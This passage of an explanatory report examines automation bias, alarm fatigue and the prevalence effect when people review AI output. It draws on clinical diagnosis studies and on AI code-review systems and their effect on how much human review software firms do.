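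Explanations seem less dangerous when readers know the subject. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases with advice from GPT-4, leaving its errors in. When its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. The figure was 31% for those who saw little or no explanation, and 80% for those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, counting only the top one.

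These percentages need some caution because GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones. Some radiologists would also have made the same mistake without help. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help, but its advantage was not significant on the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. The experiment contradicts the idea that reasoning always makes people more likely to accept an error, but it doesn't establish that reasoning protects them.

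### Doctors with newer language models

Automation bias, a common result of over-trust, is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an example from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

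*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a smaller effect in a trial in Pakistan that used a real language model. In the trial, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. That half averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output, and about 70% chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

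Both groups received advice, so the trial can't show that bad advice was worse than none. Doctors given the planted errors also received three fewer pieces of good advice, which would lower their scores even if they ignored the bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports on another experiment that did include a baseline, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy among 223 health professionals to significantly below its starting level. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

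*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), seems to contradict these results. They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses, then showed them an argument for the other one, labelled as ChatGPT's. Students changed their answer only about 15% of the time. They averaged 0.15 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), half the average in earlier research on advice. But the cases were deliberately ambiguous, so keeping the first answer was often reasonable. The students had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas the doctors in Pakistan could read it first.

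*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which 77 people completed a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip using a model whose answers contained planted, plausible falsehoods. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who adopted more of the falsehoods often skipped reading the task at the start and copied whole paragraphs, while those who adopted fewer read the task carefully and moved through the material in small steps. The experiment doesn't show whether careful reading protected people or whether people who were already sceptical read more carefully.

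### Reading silence as approval

When a verifier flags nothing, people may take this to mean that nothing is wrong, which turns highlighting into triage.

It can be reasonable to feel reassured when the program marks nothing on a mammogram. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 mammograms contained between 7 and 13 cases without prompts, and only one or two of these were cancers. A reader who felt reassured would usually have been right. In the later experiment, 9 of the 27 cases without prompts were cancers, but the readers didn't know that the program had become less reliable. They seem to have kept a habit that had worked before.

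Alberdi and colleagues suggest that missing prompts can mislead readers in two ways. A reader may stop searching too soon, or may find something suspicious and then decide it must be harmless because the program didn't mark it. Readers had instructions to look at the films before the prompts. That might keep them from stopping early, but they could still change their minds after seeing the prompts.

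### Ignoring flags after many false alarms

Alarm fatigue has the opposite cause. A verifier raises so many false alarms that people stop taking even its correct flags seriously. The mammogram program gave readers good reason to do this, since an earlier evaluation had found that it placed about two prompts on each case. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that only three or four in every 1,000 women have breast cancer in ordinary screening in North America. At those rates, a reader would see more than 500 prompts for every woman with cancer.

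If a reviewer examines only half of the flags, a verifier with 80% recall in effect has 40% recall. Raising the threshold for flagging can reduce reviewer fatigue, but it also makes it more dangerous to assume that unflagged output is correct.

The evidence for alarm fatigue in these experiments is weak. Readers recalled 81% of the cancers that the program had prompted correctly, compared with 90% for readers without prompts, but the difference was not significant. The students with the spelling checker followed false flags instead of ignoring flags. People also followed false flags in a randomised experiment with 2,159 participants, in which ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered trust in some accurate headlines, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*. A better test would raise the false-alarm rate step by step to see when people stop responding,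 which none of these experiments did.

### Missing errors because they are rare

People also miss targets more often when targets are rare, even without a verifier. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in their normal work than in this session.

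When targets are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one, decide faster that there is none, and look directly at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. This makes some sense if false alarms cause serious problems, but people don't necessarily choose to do it, and they may not realise how much they are missing.

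The prevalence effect should grow as tools improve and errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors when half the results are wrong and 40% when 1% are wrong, the same fourfold rise as in the baggage task. In 1,000 results, the reviewer would miss 50 of the poor tool's 500 errors and 4 of the better tool's 10. Far fewer errors are missed with the better tool, but someone who assumed the reviewer would still miss 10% would expect only one.

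A verifier makes errors rarer still in the results it doesn't flag. The verifier in the earlier triage example would leave only 2 of those 10 errors among 893 unflagged results. A reviewer checking these would find at most one error in about 450 results, which gives them very little reason to pay attention. About one in 13 of the 107 flagged results would be wrong, so the prevalence effect should be weaker there. This is a reason to prefer triage to highlighting if the verifier misses few errors.

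It isn't clear how far results from visual search apply to reading documents. An analyst who checks every figure against the filing compares two numbers each time, and may miss few differences even when they are rare. Reading a brief for anything that looks odd is much more like searching a bag.

### Telling people that the verifier makes mistakes

A general warning is easy to add but seems to have very little effect. Kıyak and colleagues showed half of their students the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students with the warning changed their answers 15.9% of the time, and those without it 15.3%. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and these students were already reluctant to follow the advice. A warning might do more for people who trust a tool too much.

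There is better evidence for giving reviewers more specific information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and, for each case, a rating of the advice with a green, amber or red light. Each rating was the average of those given by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

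The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show whether stating the overall accuracy would help on its own. The coloured light is itself a verifier that marks which advice to doubt, whereas an overall rate indicates only how much to doubt the advice in general. The light requires three extra model ratings per case, but probably little of the doctor's time. An organisation that wants to state an error rate has to keep measuring it on its own work. A wrong rate can be harmful, as happened with Lijo's AI reviewer when its instructions understated the number of errors.

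Training people to recognise when a model is likely to fail would be more useful than a single rate, but it has not worked reliably so far. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They found groups of questions that a model often got wrong, so there are patterns to teach. They conclude that success depends on better automatic methods for finding these patterns and on measuring whether people can use them to predict the model's errors.

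### Judging before seeing the flags

A reviewer who records a verdict before seeing any flags can't treat a lack of flags as a reason to skip the work. The students in Kıyak and colleagues' experiment rarely deferred to the model, but all of them answered before seeing its output, so the experiment can't show that answering first was the reason. Earlier experiments on advice usually collected a first answer too, yet people in them gave advice twice as much weight on average as these students did. Recording a verdict first is a plausible remedy, but the experiments described here offer little direct support for it.

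Judging every result before looking at the flags also takes much longer. In the triage example with 50 errors in 1,000 results, it would take about 102 hours instead of 13.5, if the reviewer then spent a minute on each flag. The verifier might catch errors that the reviewer missed, but it would no longer reduce the amount of reading.

Showing people arguments for both sides is an easier way to make them think for themselves. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, it raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right. Because ChatGPT was usually right, overall accuracy fell. Adding the passages to the explanation took longer than showing the passages alone and did not significantly improve accuracy.

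### Planting known errors

A manager can estimate how much a reviewer misses by planting known errors in the work. If the reviewer finds 24 of 30 errors planted over several months, the estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 61% to 92%. At six minutes per error, this adds three hours to the reviewer's work. Someone also has to write realistic errors and remove every one before the work goes out, which may take longer. Some of the planted errors must be ones the verifier misses, or a reviewer who looks only at flags could get a perfect score.

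Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but the evidence is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for the prevalence effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that improved detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of work in which targets were common and telling them whether they were right. It also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* revisits the method.

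Planting enough errors to change reviewers' behaviour can add a lot of work. If 10 of 1,000 results are wrong, raising the share of errors to 10% requires 100 planted errors, which take ten hours to review. Raising it to 50% requires 980, which nearly doubles the work. Short bursts of planted errors add less work because they raise the share only for a while.

Planted errors don't work well for measuring reviewers' attention and increasing it at the same time. They measure normal behavior only if they are too rare to affect it, as in the hospital experiment. To increase attention, they must be frequent enough to change what reviewers expect, and then the results no longer describe ordinary work.

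Rewards may help where planting errors alone doesn't. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, although rarity still influenced them more than rewards did. The gift card in the calculator experiment rewarded good performance in general, which students could improve without doubting the calculator. A manager who plants errors knows which ones a reviewer has found, so the manager could reward finding them.

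### Auditing unflagged results

Random audits of unflagged results estimate how many errors the verifier misses, and they don't depend on making reviewers more alert. If the estimate is too high, people can stop relying on the absence of a flag. An audit might have revealed that the mammogram program had become worse, which several of its users didn't notice. The support for audits is statistical, since none of the experiments here tested whether reviewers become more careful when they know that someone will audit their work or when they see the audit's results.

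Auditing mainly takes reading time, which was 30 hours for 300 results in the earlier example. The prevalence effect applies to auditors too, because errors are rare in results that a verifier has already accepted. If an auditor misses 40% of errors, 300 clean audits rule out error rates above about 1.7%, not 1%. Planting a few errors in the audit sample would show how many the auditor misses. Mixing in some flagged results with the flags hidden would also help, because the auditor couldn't tell which results the verifier had accepted.

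## Has human review fallen where verifiers are in use?

Most of the experiments so far lasted hours or weeks, but organisations that use verifiers in their daily work can show whether people end up reviewing less. The best evidence comes from breast screening, because it also covers the errors that got through. Software companies have published many more figures on review, but few on missed errors.

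### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. MASAI, a randomised trial with 105,934 women, tested whether software could identify which scans needed a second reader. In one group, the software gave each scan a risk score. Low-scoring scans went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two, with suspicious areas marked. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without the software.

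The software reduced the number of readings by 44%. If every woman in the comparison group had exactly two readings, women in the software group averaged about 1.1, so nearly nine in ten of their scans had only one reader.

The trial's final results, published in January 2026, give the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Some of these cancers grow after the scan, but others were already there and were missed. The trial found 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or about 82 and 93 women if the groups were equal in size.

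The trial tested whether the software group did worse by more than a margin set in advance (a non-inferiority test), and found that it did not. This doesn't establish that the software prevents interval cancers, since a difference of about 11 women could easily be chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups, so the saving did not come with more false alarms.

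MASAI is strong evidence that triage can reduce human work without letting more errors through, but the result doesn't carry over directly to checking a tool's output. The software was used to detect disease, not another tool's mistakes. The trial also compared triage with double reading, and a radiologist still read every scan. Only one analyst checks the nine-figure brief, so a verifier could save 44% of that work only if the analyst left some figures unchecked, and MASAI did not test leaving scans unread. The 44% is also a reduction in readings, not minutes, and a radiologist may take longer over a scan that nobody else will read.

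The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, who deliberately chose cases that an older program handled badly. MASAI used scans as they came in, so the software's mistakes were as rare as they are in ordinary screening.

### Why OpenAI's code reviewer leaves some bugs out

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, also called a merge request, which a colleague reviews before the change is merged into the shared code. AI coding agents, which write and submit code from a short instruction, can produce changes faster than colleagues can read them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 202 developers in which 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. About half said problems were hard to spot in plausible-looking code.

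OpenAI has trained a verifier for such changes as part of Codex, its coding system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted somewhat lower recall in return for higher precision. They expect programmers to bypass a verifier that is slow or noisy, and a verifier that nobody uses catches nothing. (They considered CriticGPT, the company's earlier critic, unsuitable for everyday work.) They want the verifier to post comments that score well on this measure:

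value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would take an hour to deal with if it escaped, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 20 minutes on average (30 − 5 − 5), while one with a 10% chance loses 8 minutes (6 − 5 − 9). The break-even point is about 21%. If alarm fatigue raised the time lost to each false alarm from 10 minutes to an hour, a comment would need a 54% chance of being right to be worth posting.

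The same formula rules out some comments that are certainly correct. For example, pointing out a typo in a colleague's private research notes may take more of the colleague's time than the typo would.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues accept many false alarms from automated checks in order to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no person has to read the alarms.

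Giving a verifier more information can improve both its precision and its recall. Earlier automated code reviewers typically saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

### How often programmers act on the comments

According to Trębacz and colleagues, programmers change the code in response to 52.7% of the verifier's comments. The share is 46% for comments on code written entirely by the online version of Codex and 53% for comments on code written by people. These are OpenAI's figures for its own product.

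The rate at which programmers act on comments is an imperfect measure of precision. A programmer may ignore a correct comment because the problem is too small to fix, or follow a wrong one because that is quicker than arguing. Translators often changed highlighted words that other translators left alone, and programmers may do the same with code, especially if Codex makes the edit for them.

The lower rate for Codex-written changes could mean that these changes contain fewer real errors, or that the verifier is worse at finding them. One of OpenAI's tests suggests the second explanation. On a set of known bugs, the verifier had consistently lower recall for code written by Codex than for code written by people. Codex and the verifier are the same underlying model, so they could miss the same errors. The test can't show how serious this problem is, because the set includes only bugs that an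 earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, which excludes any bug that all these models miss.

Independent evidence suggests that programmers trust comments from people more than comments from AI agents. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Programmers adopted AI agents' suggestions significantly less often than those from human reviewers. Human reviewers also gave a wider range of feedback, including questions about how the code worked and advice on testing it.

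### Google's limit and Cloudflare's overrides

Google set a stricter standard for static-analysis tools, older programs that search code for known error patterns. The false-alarm rate had to stay below about 10% for any check that posted comments during code review. Google counted any warning that programmers chose not to act on as a false alarm, even if it was technically correct.

By that definition, about 47% of the Codex verifier's comments are false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair, because designers can restrict a static-analysis tool to faults it detects reliably, while a learned verifier also comments on logic that no fixed rule covers. One serious bug can also justify several wasted checks. In the example with a ten-minute false alarm, a verifier that is right about half the time is well above the break-even point.

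Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also found that noise was the first problem to solve. Its engineers began by giving a language model the changed lines and asking it to find bugs, but it returned vague suggestions, invented errors and advice to add safeguards that were already there. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the replacement system. Up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a change, and a coordinating model removes duplicates and findings that seem wrong or trivial. Each reviewer's instructions list what not to report. The security reviewer, for example, must not report theoretical risks that would require unlikely conditions.

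Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes and reported about 1.2 findings per review. It favours approval, so a single warning does not block an otherwise clean change. When the system does block a change, a human reviewer can force it through by writing "break glass". Reviewers did this for 0.6% of changes.

An override rate of 0.6% doesn't show that false alarms are rare. Engineers need an override only when the system blocks them. They can ignore a mistaken suggestion on a change the system has approved, and the rate excludes those suggestions. Some engineers may also make an unnecessary edit to satisfy the system rather than override it.

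The average review cost $1.19. Engineers often submit corrections, so each change had 2.7 reviews on average and cost about $3.25 to review. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the system pays for itself by saving two minutes per change. Cloudflare doesn't report how long people spent on review before or after introducing it, so there is no way to tell whether it saves that much. Cloudflare also warns that the system cannot yet replace human review. It has trouble recognising why engineers chose a particular design, predicting whether a change will break other systems, and finding bugs that depend on the exact timing of events.

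### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses an unnamed software company's records of 196,212 changes by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The company reached the target after ten months. By then, it attributed about 90% of changes to AI in its internal labels.

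The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | about 39% | about 21% |
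| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

People reviewed a smaller share of the changes, but not fewer changes. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the "before" column describes early 2025, then on that scale the number of changes that someone reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number that nobody but the author looked at rose from 11 to about 99.

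Most of the added human review consisted of approvals without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. The records don't show whether a silent approval followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong or was just a single click.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, usually because it caused a problem, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes by the end. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, programmers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature.

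This is weak evidence that the code was equally good. Someone has to notice a problem before reverting a change, and people may notice fewer problems in code that nobody read. Reverts per developer rose, but other changes rose faster. He and colleagues point out that their measures don't cover defects, incidents or code that will be hard to maintain.

The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of changes nobody merged rose from 9% to 15%, though the paper describes the merge rate as essentially flat. Reviewers may have been rejecting more bad code, or agents may have made it so easy to start a change that programmers abandoned more of them. Either way, a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the process that decides what to merge has become more lenient.

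The fall in human review is more worrying if the AI reviewers resembled those at OpenAI and Cloudflare, which are designed not to report doubtful problems. That is risky if nobody else reads the change. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Review at 655 firms

One company with unlimited AI budgets and a target for merged changes may not be typical. Two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work, to compare firms before and after they adopted coding agents. The November 2026 version of their working paper, summarised by Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

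After adoption, firms produced 35.7% more changes, and the time from submitting a change to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took longer. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms devoted 22.7% less labour to writing code and 43.4% more to reviewing it. People still did most of the reviewing, although 79.1% of the firms had adopted AI review tools.

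Human review had therefore not fallen at these firms. Woodruff concludes that the typical firm responded to agents by reviewing code more carefully, and withdraws his earlier claim that most teams approve the code without properly checking it. His new conclusion may be too strong. If 43.4% more labour went into reviewing 35.7% more changes, the labour per change rose by only about 6%. The longer approval times mainly show that changes spent more time waiting or going back and forth.

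The number of comments per change rose by 38.6%, but AI reviewers may account for much of that. In an earlier version of the paper, which used data up to March 2026, comments had risen by 35% and AI agents wrote 23% of them, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). If the 35% includes AI comments, human comments rose by only about 4%. But in the same version, people were sending changes back for correction almost twice as often, which suggests that they were still reading the changes and that the code needed correcting.

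Adding reviewers is difficult. In the firms' data, the reviewer already knew the code in 82.8% of reviews. A new employee can't take over much of that work until they have learned how the program fits together.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents. This is mildly reassuring, but the working paper has no data on incidents such as website outages, and it has not yet been peer-reviewed. Woodruff adds that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

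The delays in review may explain why more code has not led to much more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which uses data on more than 100,000 developers, estimates that successive kinds of AI tool raised coding activity by 180% but software releases by only 30%. This gap is consistent with people still having to do some steps in the process.

### Which changes go unread?

Some companies now let a verifier approve code changes without human review. At Assembled, which makes customer support software, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted coding agents. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes how the company responded with an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes so that people can concentrate on the rest. Wang, the company's chief technology officer, calls the early results very promising.

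This kind of triage depends on recognising which changes are low-risk, and size is a poor guide. A single altered line can let anyone log in without a password. Cloudflare's system normally assigns the fewest AI reviewers to changes of ten lines or fewer, but it assigns the full set to any change that touches security-related files, however short. Many individual developers seem to follow a similar principle. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, half of 203 respondents said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. Only 12% said they relied on another AI tool to review agents' code.

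Without such a policy, how much review a change gets may depend more on who submits it than on what it contains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects run by 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that showed signs of AI.

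The gap disappears when the calculation is weighted by contributor, so that a few very active people no longer dominate it. The gap is much larger for a group the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. The review rate for their changes fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so their changes were already reviewed less often than other contributors' changes.

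This makes it difficult to attribute all of the missing review to verifiers, or even to AI. The studies of firms have the same problem, because they compare periods before and after people began using coding agents, and AI review tools spread at about the same time. At the company He and colleagues studied, we can't tell how many of the unread changes a person would have reviewed without an AI reviewer. Some would probably have waited in a queue, and people might have approved others unread.

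### Effort saved or effort skipped

Suppose two companies each merge 1,000 changes a month, and each stops reviewing 320 of them. At 20 minutes per review, each saves about 107 hours of reviewing. The first company's 320 unreviewed changes contain no bugs that a reviewer would have caught, while the second's contain ten, each of which takes ten hours to trace and repair after customers run into it. The two companies have the same review statistics, but the second has saved only about seven hours, before counting any harm to its customers.

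Companies have a strong incentive to reduce review whether or not it is safe. Woodruff reports a simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review stays at its present pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. A manager could shorten approval times by giving reviewers smaller changes and better tests, or by telling a model to approve more changes, and Woodruff points out that the two would look the same on a dashboard.

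To tell them apart, a company would have to trace each production incident, security hole and later bug fix to the change that caused it, and record whether a person had reviewed that change. It would also need to count the time spent on repairs, including time spent by other teams. Trębacz and colleagues come closest when they write that fewer merged changes at OpenAI now need a later bug fix, but they give no numbers or comparison group.

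Even complete records could mislead, because companies choose which changes to leave unread. If they choose the safest ones, unread changes will cause fewer problems than reviewed ones, even if review would have prevented some of those problems. MASAI avoided this by assigning women to the two kinds of screening at random. A software company could do the same with changes that its verifier accepts, sending a random half to a human reviewer and merging the rest without review. The reviewers would find problems that the verifier missed, and comparing later incidents between the two groups would show how many the reviews prevented.

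Such a trial would be practical for a large company if the effect were big. Suppose 1% of changes cause an incident when a person has reviewed them, and 2% do when nobody has. With about 2,300 changes in each group, a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The company that He and colleagues studied averaged about 7,000 changes a month, so it could assign enough changes within a month and then wait for the incidents. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% would take about 43,000 changes in each group, and the two groups together would take up roughly a year of the company's average output. Code that works but is hard to maintain would take even longer to detect, because the problem appears only when someone tries to change it.
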